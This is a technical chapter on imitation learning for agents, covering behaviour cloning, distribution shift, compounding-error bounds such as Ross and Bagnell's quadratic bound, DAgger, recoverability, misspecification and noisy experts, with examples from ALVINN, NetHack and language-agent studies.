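For example, an expert might run the tests before submitting half of the time, and succeed 80% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't, or 60% overall. It ran the tests in two-thirds of its successes. A learner that imitates only those successes would therefore run the tests two-thirds of the time and succeed 67% of the time, slightly more often than the expert.

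Keeping only successful demonstrations makes difficult tasks rarer in the data. If an expert solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, a dataset that was half easy and half hard becomes 90% easy. Filtering also discards many examples of an expert recovering from problems. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes successful trajectories, which show how to complete a task, from recovery segments, which show how to continue after something goes wrong.

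Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025, *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*) found a way to use parts of an expert's failed attempts. Their expert, GPT-4, completed only about 35% of the training tasks in WebShop, so the rest had no successful demonstration. The learner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then added its own successes to the data over further rounds, but about half of the tasks without a demonstration remained unsolved. In many of these, it picked a product from the first page even when none was suitable. GPT-4 had correctly clicked "Next" in some of the same tasks before failing for another reason.

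To find the expert's useful steps, the researchers started the learner from evenly spaced states along each expert trajectory and let it finish the task. Suppose the learner fails from the start, succeeds from turn 4, fails from turn 8 and succeeds again from turn 12. The expert's first four actions must have helped, the next four did damage, and the four after that repaired it. The training data then includes the helpful actions and the repair, each followed by the learner's own successful ending, and omits the harmful actions. The researchers kept at most one solution for each starting state so that a few tasks would not dominate.

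This method completed 62% of WebShop tasks, against 53.6% for the same kind of training on successes alone and 35.6% for GPT-4 itself. It also scored above 81 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, which Lan and colleagues report as a record. Because it removes harmful steps, it can use cheaper and weaker experts such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it needs a reward, many extra attempts, and an environment that can restart from any state, such as a simulated shop rather than a real one, where an order can't be undone.

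### The expert knew something the learner cannot see

Even a perfect demonstration can be a bad lesson. Suppose a key is in one of ten drawers, and the expert has a plan of the building that shows which one. Every demonstration goes straight to the right drawer. The learner has no plan, so the best it can do is copy the expert's average behaviour. If z is the hidden information, the cloned policy tends towards

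π(a | s) = Σ_z p(z | s) · π_E(a | s, z)

where π_E is the expert's policy. The learner opens a random drawer and is right one time in ten. More demonstrations do not help, and none shows what to do after opening the wrong drawer. An agent that simply tried the drawers in order would always find the key, after 5.5 attempts on average.

Hidden information may explain part of the gap in NetHack. AutoAscend keeps detailed records of what it has seen, and Tuyls and colleagues found that the cloning loss kept falling considerably as they extended the learner's history to 4,096 steps. It also fell when they showed the learner the character's inventory, which AutoAscend uses but earlier studies had left out. The ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* describes a similar problem with menus. Learners that do not receive the game as text see them only partly or not at all, and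 may not be able to tell whether one is open.

The simplest remedy is to give the expert the same information as the learner. In Sorokin and colleagues' household game, the request left out something the agent needed to know, such as where to put an object. The expert received the same incomplete request and had to ask, so the learner trained on its demonstrations also learned to ask.

Giving the learner more information is another possible remedy, but it helps only if the learner can use it. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, let a Gin Rummy agent see its opponent's cards during reinforcement learning, and it played no better.

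### The learner copies the wrong cue

Causal confusion happens when a learner bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's choice but does not cause it. For example, an expert might walk down a corridor for 19 steps and turn at the end. A learner that always repeats the previous action predicts 19 of the 20 moves correctly but walks into the wall. It would do equally well on held-out demonstrations, because the same pattern holds there. Low loss therefore doesn't prove that the learner can do the task, even though lower loss went with higher scores in NetHack and Atari.

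In language-agent tasks, the state includes everything the expert wrote earlier, so it contains many cues that accompany the expert's actions without causing them. If the expert always writes "the fix works" before submitting a patch, the learner may submit whenever that sentence appears in its own text, whether or not it ran the tests. Data in which the cue appears without the real cause, or the reverse, would correct this, but a competent expert seldom produces any.

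Causal confusion is hard to diagnose from poor results alone. Kelidari and colleagues also had their Gin Rummy agent imitate a language model's choices, and its play collapsed. They suggest causal confusion as one explanation, but another is that their small network could not represent the rule behind the choices. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### The expert's style does not suit the learner

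Language adds a problem that Atari does not have. Two experts can make the same decision and explain it in very different words, and cloning trains the learner on the words as well. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, measured how much this matters for small web agents learning from GPT-5.5. They used perplexity, which shows how surprising a text of n tokens is to a model:

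perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | state, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means the model would have written exactly the same text. If the learner gives its own tokens a typical probability of 0.8 and the expert's tokens 0.2, the perplexities are 1.25 and 5. The expert's corrections had several times the perplexity of the learner's own writing. The gap was largest in the reasoning, and the actions had much lower perplexity. As a result, the tokens of the corrected action made up only a few percent of the loss, and training mostly taught the learner phrasing.

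Ishmam and Marino first cloned GPT-5.5's successful runs into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and let it attempt the training tasks. When the Qwen model failed, GPT-5.5 identified the first wrong step and rewrote the reasoning, notes and action from that step onwards. For the main method, they also showed GPT-5.5 three samples of the Qwen model's writing and told it to copy the style but not the decisions. The table shows success rates on TimeWarp, a set of tasks on websites styled after different eras of the internet. All versions used the same loss, which gives more weight to reasoning that makes the right action more probable.

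| Source of the corrections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Expert, in the learner's style | 41.1% |
| Expert, in its own style | 33.0% |
| Learner proposes, expert judges or fixes | 27.8% |
| Expert, then rewritten by the learner | 25.9% |
| Learner alone | 24.3% |
| Expert takes over and finishes the task | 17.5% |

Cloning the expert's full responses, without any corrections, gave 29.8%, and cloning only its actions gave 9.7%. The expert completed about 71%. Matching the learner's style added 8.1 percentage points, about twice the standard error of the difference. Results were poor when the learner did the rewriting, which suggests that a small model can damage the reasoning while rephrasing it. The takeover result reflects more than style, because the learner then trains on states that only the expert reached.

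The strongest agent is not always the best expert to copy. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 on work in a computer terminal, but models that copied DeepSeek generalised better. The paper's explanation is that DeepSeek's demonstrations showed more of the work in the terminal, including commands that inspected the files before a change and checked the result afterwards. A learner cannot copy these checks from a stronger model that leaves them out because it does not need them.

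### Whether a copy can beat its expert

A clone that copies an expert perfectly performs only as well as the expert. The Atari clones' scores, for example, levelled off at the experts' averages. A clone can do better if the expert's mistakes are random. Suppose an expert chooses correctly 80% of the time at each of ten turns, and one mistake ruins the task. The expert completes the task 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. A clone that reproduces these probabilities also succeeds 11% of the time, but one that always takes its most probable action succeeds every time, because the expert's most common action in every state is the right one.

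The majority vote is reliable only with enough demonstrations. With two possible actions at each turn and five examples of each state, the majority is right 94% of the time, and the clone completes 55% of tasks. With 25 examples, it completes more than 99%. Language agents rarely see the same state twice, so the learner must pool examples from similar states, which is less reliable. A theorem on compounding error shows that a noisy expert also takes more demonstrations to copy.

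Copying the expert's most common choice makes systematic mistakes worse. If the expert chooses correctly only 40% of the time and makes the same wrong choice in the other 60%, the clone is always wrong. Removing failed demonstrations can help if the right choice leads to success often enough to become the majority in those that remain.

In the household game of Sorokin and colleagues, a clone with 10 million parameters completed 67.2% of the test tasks, nearly matching the 67.9% completed by the expert, a model with 26 billion parameters. A smaller agent, with 5 million parameters, reached 74.4% after cloning and then reinforcement learning.

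## Distribution shift and the quadratic growth of error

A cloned policy can match its expert in almost every demonstrated state and still fail at the task, because its mistakes can take it to states the demonstrations do not cover. This problem appeared early, in the driving network ALVINN.

### ALVINN's shifted images

Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevy van. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The pictures showed the road from many positions and angles, and the target for each was the curve that would bring the van back to the centre, so even this version's training data included examples of recovery. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

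Generating the pictures took about six hours of computer time, and busier roads would have required a much more elaborate generator. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau trained the network on a person's driving instead. It received the live camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as the target, and it learned to drive in about five minutes. But a good driver stays near the middle of the road, so these examples never showed how to steer back to it. Pomerleau had warned in the 1988 paper that examples of accurate driving would not be enough.

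Pomerleau generated the missing examples in software. A program made 14 more images from each camera image, showing the view as if the van were shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and turned up to 6 degrees off course. It also changed the steering target for each new image so that the van would head for the same point on the road as before. The trained network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993) reports that a later version reached 55 miles per hour.

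This remedy worked because driving has simple geometry. Pomerleau knew where the camera was, so he could calculate both what it would see from the wrong position and how to steer back. No such formula exists for a codebase after a bad edit, so someone has to find out what the agent would read next and decide how it should respond.

### What distribution shift means

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the problem with the states that each policy reaches. Let d_π(s) be the average share of turns that policy π spends in state s, and d_E(s) the same share for the expert. Let ℓ(s, π) be the probability that π departs from the expert's action in s. The learner then has two error rates:

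error on the expert's states: e = Σ_s d_E(s) · ℓ(s, π)

error on the learner's own states: e_own = Σ_s d_π(s) · ℓ(s, π)

Distribution shift is the difference between d_E and d_π. Cloning reduces e, but the learner's results depend on e_own.

Developers hold back some demonstrations to detect overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples from the same source. This test doesn't detect errors caused by distribution shift, because the held-out demonstrations also come from d_E and therefore measure e, not e_own. If the expert never reaches a state, d_E(s) is zero, and the learner can do anything there without changing e. For example, if the expert always stays near the centre line, two networks that steer identically there have the same e, even if one steers back from the verge and the other drives off the road.

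More demonstrations usually prevent memorisation. They help with distribution shift only indirectly, by making the learner stray less often from the states the expert visits. Once it has strayed, its behaviour is as uncertain as before.

Distribution shift, as defined here, comes from the learner's own actions, so it does not include changes in the surroundings that have other causes. For example, Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. When the van drove the other way, it swerved from side to side, because the network had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left.

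The distribution shift is zero at turn 1 because the task sets the first state, whether the expert or the cloned agent is playing. It can grow in later turns as more runs leave the expert's path.

### Deriving the bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how much harm this can do in the worst case. Suppose each turn has a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a task under policy π. Suppose also that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, so any other action counts as a mistake. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) gives the full proof, which reduces to four steps.

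1. Let eₜ be the learner's chance of a mistake at turn t in the states the expert reaches at that turn. The average of e₁, e₂, …, e_H is the error rate e.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in one of the expert's states. The chance that its first mistake comes at turn t is therefore at most eₜ.
3. After a mistake, the error rate gives no information about the learner's behaviour. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on that turn and every later one, which makes H − t + 1 turns.
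4. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up the turns gives

J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ Σₜ eₜ · (H − t + 1).

If the error rate is the same at every turn, the right-hand side is

e · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = e · H(H + 1)/2,

or about eH²/2. Ross and Bagnell state the bound as eH², twice as much, because their theorem allows the mistakes to cluster at the beginning of the task, where each one can cost nearly H turns.

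Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon compare this sum with the loss when mistakes don't affect later turns. Each mistake then spoils only one turn, so the total is eH. Compounding error can therefore multiply the loss by about H/2, so a 1% error rate may be harmless in a short task but ruinous in a long one.

### The 50-turn task

For the agent with a 1% error rate on a 50-turn task, the bound is 0.01 × 50 × 51/2, or 12.75 lost turns. Without compounding, the loss would be half a turn.

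The bound is slightly too high because it allows for a first mistake at every turn, even in runs that have already made one. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the sum that avoids this. The first mistake comes at turn t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t − 1) and costs 51 − t turns, so the expected loss is

Σₜ 0.01 · 0.99^(t − 1) · (51 − t) = 50 − 99 · (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 10.9 turns.

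An agent that recovers quickly from mistakes loses far fewer turns. If each mistake wastes three turns, including the one on which it happens, the expected loss is about 50 × 0.01 × 3, or 1.5 turns. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end and any mistake causes failure, the agent succeeds in only the 61% of runs that contain no mistake.

The table repeats the calculation for other lengths, always with a 1% error rate.

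| Turns | Bound on lost turns | Lost turns, no recovery | Lost turns, three per mistake | Success if any mistake is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.25 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 78% |
| 50 | 12.75 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 3 | 37% |
| 200 | 201 | 114.3 | 6 | 13% |

With recovery, doubling the task's length doubles the loss. Without recovery, going from 25 to 50 turns multiplies the loss by 3.6, close to the fourfold increase in the bound. The growth then slows because an agent can't lose more turns than the task has. At 200 turns, the bound exceeds the total number of turns in the task, so it is no longer useful.

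The last column follows a different rule. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), a paper on judging robot and game policies from recorded data, adapts the proof to tasks with a single reward at the end. A failed run then counts as one failure, however early it went wrong, so the chance of failure is at most eH. For 50 turns, this upper bound is 50%, compared with a 39% chance of failure when the mistakes are independent.

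This bound grows linearly with length rather than quadratically, mostly because the two bounds measure reward in different units. When each turn earns a point, a perfect run scores 50, and an agent that loses 10.9 points loses 22% of the reward. When the only reward is a final pass or fail, the same agent loses 39%. The linear bound therefore doesn't mean that tasks with one final reward are easier for a clone.

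*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* also defines error more narrowly, counting only actions that make success impossible. If one in four of the 50-turn agent's departures does so, its error rate under this definition is 0.25% per turn and it succeeds 88% of the time.

### A game that reaches the bound

A small game shows that this bound can be reached. A character walks along a castle wall for H turns, and on each turn the player presses Walk or Jump. On the wall, pressing Walk loses no points. Pressing Jump drops the character into the moat, and the player loses 1 point on that turn and on every further turn spent there. The moat has a ladder, and pressing Jump beside it puts the character back on the wall for the next turn.

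The expert always walks, so the demonstrations contain only Walk. Suppose the learner presses Jump 1% of the time on the wall. In the moat, it always presses Walk, because that was the right answer in every training example, so it never climbs out. Over 50 turns, it loses the 10.9 turns calculated above. With an error rate of 0.1%, it loses 1.254 turns and the bound is 1.275, so the loss is close to the bound when mistakes are rare.

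The expected loss reaches the larger figure, eH², if the learner makes all its mistakes on the first turn. If it jumps on the first turn in half its runs and never jumps later, its error rate averaged over the 50 turns is still 1%, but half its runs lose all 50 turns, for an expected loss of 25. If it jumps only on the last turn, again in half its runs, the expected loss is half a turn. An average error rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any expected loss from 0.5 to 25 turns. Under pass-or-fail scoring, where a fall at any point fails the run, both learners fail half the time.

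Ross and colleagues report that in Ross and Bagnell's example, the learner's total cost is (1 − eH) · J(π_E) + eH². The expert's cost in the castle game is zero, so the formula again gives 25.

The ladder gives a developer a way to reduce this loss. An expert who fell in would climb out on the next turn, but no demonstration shows this because the expert never falls. If the learner also trained on what the expert would do in the moat, it would lose two turns per fall, and the expected loss would drop from 10.9 to about 1. DAgger, the classic remedy for distribution shift, collects this kind of data. Without a ladder, this training would not help, although the original demonstrations would look the same.

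Generating a sequence can go wrong in a similar way. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each symbol from the correct previous symbol, but in use has to rely on its own previous output. With a 1% error rate and 50 symbols, their formula gives an average of 9.4 wrong symbols, compared with 0.5 for a model that always receives the correct previous symbol. The formula applies to a string of zeros and ones in which each symbol should repeat the last, so after one slip every later symbol is wrong until a second slip reverses the first. Language agents are likewise trained on the expert's earlier text, but in use they continue from their own.

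These examples show how much loss a given error rate can cause, but not that cloning would produce that error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, a cloned learner would lose nothing after a single demonstration. The same is true of the castle game, where a learner only has to discover that Walk is always the correct action on the wall.

A harder game removes this escape. Suppose there are many kinds of wall, and the safe button depends on both the kind of wall and the turn number, so that nothing learned at one turn helps at another. With N demonstrations and S possible states, the learner will sometimes meet a state at a turn for which it has no example, and it has to guess. The chance of this is at most about S/N per turn, which takes the place of e. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for every learning method there is some task on which the expected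 loss is at least a constant times

S · H² / N,

and that cloning a consistent expert never does worse than this by more than a constant factor. The lower limit applies even if the learner can question the expert while it plays. In the worst case, then, a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same loss. For a developer who pays $400 for each demonstration, that is a steep price for longer tasks.

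### Premises that may not hold for language agents

The quadratic bound's assumptions differ most clearly from language-agent tasks in how they treat reward. The bound penalizes every turn spent off course, but most tasks for language agents end in a single test, such as whether the patch works, so the linear bound fits them better. A per-turn penalty still makes sense to whoever pays for the tokens, since an agent that has gone off course keeps running up costs until it stops.

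The assumption of worst-case loss after a mistake is also doubtful. A coding agent that edits the wrong file can usually see that the tests still fail, undo the change and look elsewhere. Its demonstrations may never show such a recovery, but its pretraining data include much text by people fixing their own errors. Neither ALVINN nor the learner in the castle game had such pretraining.

Some mistakes do ruin the rest of the episode. An agent can't take back a submitted patch or a sent email, and if it misreads the bug report, it may write tests for the wrong behaviour and pass them all. Its mistaken reasoning also stays in the state, where later turns can build on it.

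Even a small share of irreversible mistakes becomes important as tasks get longer. Suppose that one mistake in ten is irreversible and each of the others loses the agent three turns. At a 1% error rate, the agent loses about 2.6 turns out of 50, nearly half of them to irreversible mistakes. Over 200 turns, irreversible mistakes account for more than three-quarters of the lost turns, because the loss they cause grows roughly with the square of the task's length, while the loss from other mistakes grows in proportion to it. For long tasks, a developer may therefore gain more by making a few actions reversible, or by asking for confirmation before them, than by reducing the error rate everywhere.

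The derivation also assumes that each state has one right action. When the expert's choices vary, Rajaraman and colleagues replace the error rate with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the expert's policy and the learned policy give to any set of actions. The bound is still quadratic, but it is informative only if actions with the same effect count as the same action whatever their wording, as they do in the 50-turn example. People may disagree about which actions have the same effect.

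The hardest premise to judge is that the error rate stays fixed as tasks lengthen. It could easily rise, because longer tasks tend to contain harder steps and the agent has to find what it needs in a longer record, or in a summary of one. It could also fall, because a 100-turn demonstration contains twice as many examples as a 50-turn one, and a language agent uses the same model on every turn. Unlike in the harder castle game, what it learns about reading an error message at turn 5 is still useful at turn 80. If doubling the length halves the error rate, the bound rises from 12.75 turns to 25.25 instead of 50.5, and the share of the task lost stays almost the same. Later theorems formalise this sharing between turns and show that the penalty for length disappears under some conditions.

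## When errors do not compound and when they grow exponentially

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and the loss grows at different rates under different assumptions. If the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little extra loss, and the learner makes few mistakes in the states it reaches itself, the loss grows only linearly with the task's length. If the learner uses the same parameters at every turn, length may have no effect. But a slightly noisy expert can make the number of demonstrations needed grow exponentially.

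### Recoverability

Let Q_E(s, a) be the expected cost of the rest of the task if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert plays every turn after that. Let a_E be the expert's own action in s. A task is μ-recoverable if, for every state and action,

Q_E(s, a) − Q_E(s, a_E) ≤ μ.

So μ is the most points that one wrong action can lose when the expert takes over on the next turn. In the castle game with a ladder, μ is 2, because a player who jumps loses one point on that turn and another while the expert climbs out. Without the ladder, μ is 50 in a 50-turn game, because a player who jumps on the first turn loses a point on every turn.

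A short argument turns this into a bound. Start with a run that the expert plays from beginning to end. Then let the learner play the first turn and the expert the rest, then let the learner play the first two turns, and so on until the learner plays them all. Each change replaces the expert with the learner on one turn, in a state that the learner's own play has reached. The change costs nothing if the two agree and at most μ if they don't. Adding up the H changes gives

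J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ μ · H · e_own,

where e_own is the learner's error rate in its own states. With μ = 2 and an error rate of 1%, the learner loses at most 1 point in 50 turns and 2 points in 100.

Cloning does not guarantee this, because it reduces the error rate in the expert's states but not necessarily in the clone's. The clone in the castle game presses the wrong button on 1% of its turns on the wall but on every later turn in the moat. Its error rate in the states it visits is therefore about 22%, and the ladder does not help it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small tasks that differ only in how quickly the expert can return to the right path. The table shows how fast the loss can grow if the learner keeps an error rate of ε in the states it trained on.

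| Turns the expert needs to recover | Cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | εH² | εH |
| k | εH² | kεH |
| Recovery is impossible | εH² | εH² |

DAgger does better in the first two tasks because it trains on the expert's answers in the learner's own states. In the third, those answers come too late. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) points out that the loss stays linear there only if the error rate falls in inverse proportion to the task's length. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of turns in a 50-turn task would need to cut that to 0.25% in a 200-turn task.

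When the only reward is a final pass or fail, the harm done by a wrong action is the drop it causes in the expert's chance of success. Suppose the expert would complete 80% of tasks from some state, but only 76% after the learner edits the wrong file. If every mistake were like this, a 50-turn agent with a 1% error rate would have a success rate about 2 percentage points below the expert's. But μ is the largest drop over all possible actions, so a single irreversible action, such as emailing the wrong client, would raise it to 0.8 even if the learner almost never took that action. The same derivation works with the average drop caused by the mistakes the learner actually makes, which is usually more informative.

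Recoverability also depends on the expert, since a strong programmer can rescue a codebase that a weak one can't. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) provides some direct evidence for language agents. In the study, a stronger model took over late in an untrained learner's attempts, from the states where the two disagreed most. The stronger model could still finish the task, and in every environment it did better than the learner had from the same states. Many of the learner's mistakes were therefore recoverable for that expert. Estimating μ would also require the expert's success rate from just before each mistake.

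### Questioning the expert is not always enough

Without an assumption such as recoverability, querying the expert cannot remove the quadratic dependence on episode length H. The lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues, S · H²/N for S states and N demonstrations, still holds because some states remain unvisited even after N episodes of queries. In those states the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads. There are therefore tasks where DAgger can't improve on cloning.

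Knowing how the environment responds helps. If the learner knows the probability of every transition and the expert always acts the same way in a given state, Rajaraman and colleagues' method reduces the loss to at most about S · H^1.5/N. At 50 turns, this lowers the bound by a factor of about seven. The learner copies the expert in states the demonstrations cover, and elsewhere chooses actions that make its runs resemble the expert's as closely as possible. Developers of coding agents have something similar in a sandbox, where the agent can run any command and see what happens. However, they learn about only one command at a time, while the theorem assumes complete knowledge.

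### How the horizon drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached a much more favourable result for cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, where they analysed the probability of whole trajectories instead of the error rate on each turn.

Under a policy π, the probability of a trajectory is

P_π(trajectory) = p(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where Πₜ means the product over all turns. The environment determines every factor except π(aₜ | sₜ), so the logarithm of this probability equals Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) plus terms that the learner cannot change. Minimising the cloning loss therefore selects the policy that makes the demonstrations, taken as whole trajectories, most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and they have long known how quickly it approaches the truth.

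The usual measure of that approach is the squared Hellinger distance:

D²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(τ) · Q(τ)),

where the sum covers all trajectories τ. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no trajectory in common. Let |Π| be the number of policies the learner could end up with, and suppose the expert's policy is one of them. After N demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

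D² ≤ log(|Π| / δ) / N.

The horizon does not appear in this bound.

Two policies that produce nearly the same trajectories earn nearly the same reward, because the total reward depends only on the trajectory. If that total lies between 0 and R and the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the learner's expected reward is at most 2R · D² below the expert's. For example, the 50-turn agent with a 1% error rate follows the expert's whole path 61% of the time. If the environment is also predictable, D² is 1 − √0.61, or 0.22. The agent then fails at most 44 percentage points more often than the expert, which is close to its 39% chance of leaving the expert's path.

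Combining the two steps gives a loss of at most 2R · log(|Π| / δ) / N, which depends on the length of the task only through R and |Π|. A language agent uses the same parameters at every turn, so |Π| need not grow with the task. Longer demonstrations then lower the error rate per turn as fast as they add turns, so the chance of leaving the path stays the same. If the learner instead had a separate rule for each turn, chosen from |Π₁| candidates, log |Π| would be H · log |Π₁|, and each rule would get only one example per demonstration.

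These possibilities make four cases. The table leaves out constants and the small effect of δ.

| Reward | Parameters | Loss after N demonstrations | If the horizon doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in total | Shared by all turns | log \|Π\| / N | No change |
| At most 1 in total | Separate for each turn | H · log \|Π₁\| / N | Doubles |
| Up to 1 per turn | Shared by all turns | H · log \|Π\| / N | Doubles |
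| Up to 1 per turn | Separate for each turn | H² · log \|Π₁\| / N | Quadruples |

The last row matches the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, so the two results do not conflict. A language agent that must pass a final test belongs in the first row. In the third row, the loss and the available reward both double, so the share lost is the same.

The theorem is more useful for predicting the effect of length than for deciding how many demonstrations to buy. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the bound would stay above 1, and so be uninformative, until the developer had more than 170 billion demonstrations. A simple count of policies includes all of these settings, although pretraining makes most of them irrelevant.

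The bound is also weaker if the expert's choices vary, as a language model's do when it samples its output. The loss is then proportional to R · D instead of R · D², so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations rather than twice as many. With a reward on every turn, R equals H, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss again grows with the square of the horizon.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about length by cloning trained experts on tasks of different lengths. The tasks were controlling a simulated two-legged walker, playing the Atari game Beamrider, driving a simulated car, and completing strings of correctly nested brackets. For a given number of demonstrations, longer runs did not make the clone worse relative to its expert with the walker or in Beamrider. These conditions were favourable because the experts were neural networks, whose behaviour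 another network can represent. Under the theorem, the loss can still rise if longer tasks need a more complicated policy, as they might when longer strings contain more deeply nested brackets.

### A learner that cannot represent the expert

Theorists call a problem misspecified when the expert's policy is not among those the learner could adopt. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from robotics. A car's software may not recognise the police hand signals that a human driver understands, and a humanoid robot cannot make some of the movements of the person it copies. For a language agent, the problem could be misspecified because only the expert has certain information, like the building plan in the drawer example, or because the learner is too small to reproduce a larger model's reasoning.

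The error can then depend on the horizon H again, even with the log loss. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that cloning may select a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is larger than that of the best policy available to the learner, by a factor proportional to H. If the best available policy is at a distance of 0.001, the selected policy's distance, leaving out constants, would be 0.05 at 50 turns and 0.2 at 200, even with unlimited data.

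Cloning can select the worse of two policies. In an extreme case, one candidate reproduces 99.9% of the expert's runs exactly but gives zero probability to an action in the remaining runs. Its cloning loss is infinite as soon as that action appears in the data. Another candidate is mediocre everywhere but never gives any action zero probability, so its loss is finite and cloning selects it. When the expert is a model whose probabilities the developer can read, mixing a small share of the expert's probability into the learner's when computing the loss prevents infinite losses, but a factor of roughly H remains.

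Rohatgi and colleagues proved that every method built from separate losses for each turn can incur this factor, including Forward, an early interactive method in which the learner queries the expert. A different estimator avoids it by comparing candidate policies on whole trajectories, but it needs too much computation to be practical. Their proof of the barrier uses policies that share nothing between turns and a mismatch that shrinks exponentially with the horizon. The result therefore limits what can be guaranteed in theory, but language models that share parameters between turns may do better.

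Interaction is useful here for a different reason than in the castle game. A learner that can't copy everything must make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it has to act in the environment to find out which ones are serious. The expert's states may even be the wrong ones to practise from. Their example is a robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there by itself. Demonstrations by weaker agents can then be useful, because they cover states that the learner can reach.

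A learner might also match the expert's results without being able to match its behaviour. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Viano and colleagues to this effect. The theorem requires interaction and a learner that can represent how much reward the expert would earn after each action. For example, a small model may be able to tell that running the tests is a good idea even if it could never write the expert's explanation.

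### Continuous actions

All these results treat an action as right or wrong, which does not suit a steering angle or the force in a robot's joint. A learner never matches these values exactly, so each turn adds a small error, and later turns can magnify it. If a deviation grows by 5% per turn, it is 11 times larger after 50 turns and 132 times larger after 100.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this exponential growth can occur even in systems where disturbances would die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert whose policy keeps it stable but would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates closely risks making one of them unstable. The result covers smooth policies that choose each action from the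 current state, with at most a fixed amount of randomness.

Two common practices in robotics avoid this exponential growth in error under suitable conditions, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026). One is to commit to several actions at a time without looking at the state in between. The other is to disturb the expert's movements while recording, so that the demonstrations show how to correct small deviations. Language agents choose from a finite set of tokens, so this growth mainly concerns robots.

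### A noisy expert

Disturbing the expert's movements can help because the recording still shows the action the expert intended. It is much more harmful if the recorded actions themselves are sometimes wrong. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert who follows a good policy π* most of the time but, with probability η on each turn, takes an action from a noise distribution ν instead:

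π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s).

The learner trains only on the noisy expert's play, but the aim is to perform as well as the clean policy π*. For example, if a programmer runs the wrong command on one turn in twenty, the agent should learn the right command without copying the mistakes.

For a learner that has only recordings, Sriraman and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the clean expert grows as

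(1 − η)^−(H + 2) · log |Π| / ε,

and they proved that in the worst case no method using only recordings can avoid the exponential growth. The table shows the first factor, which is 1 for an expert without noise.

| Noise rate | 50 turns | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 14 | 187 | 32,000 |
| 10% | 240 | 46,000 | 1.7 billion |

The growth becomes serious once the expert makes more than about one slip per task. A 1% noise rate is nearly harmless over 50 turns, but a 5% rate over 200 turns averages ten slips per demonstration.

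Few demonstrations stay on the right path to the end. Suppose a majority vote needs 25 examples of a state to filter out the expert's slips, and any slip takes the expert off the path for good. If the expert slips on 5% of turns, only 0.6% of demonstrations reach the hundredth turn without a slip, so collecting 25 examples from that turn takes about 4,000 demonstrations. Collecting 25 from the two-hundredth turn takes about 680,000. The developer still pays for the failed demonstrations even if only the successful ones are kept.

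Asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches breaks this link between turns. If the expert gives a wrong answer at turn 10, the mistake spoils only that answer, because the learner does not have to act on it. Once the learner plays the first 99 turns correctly, every attempt reaches turn 100, so 25 attempts give 25 expert answers there.

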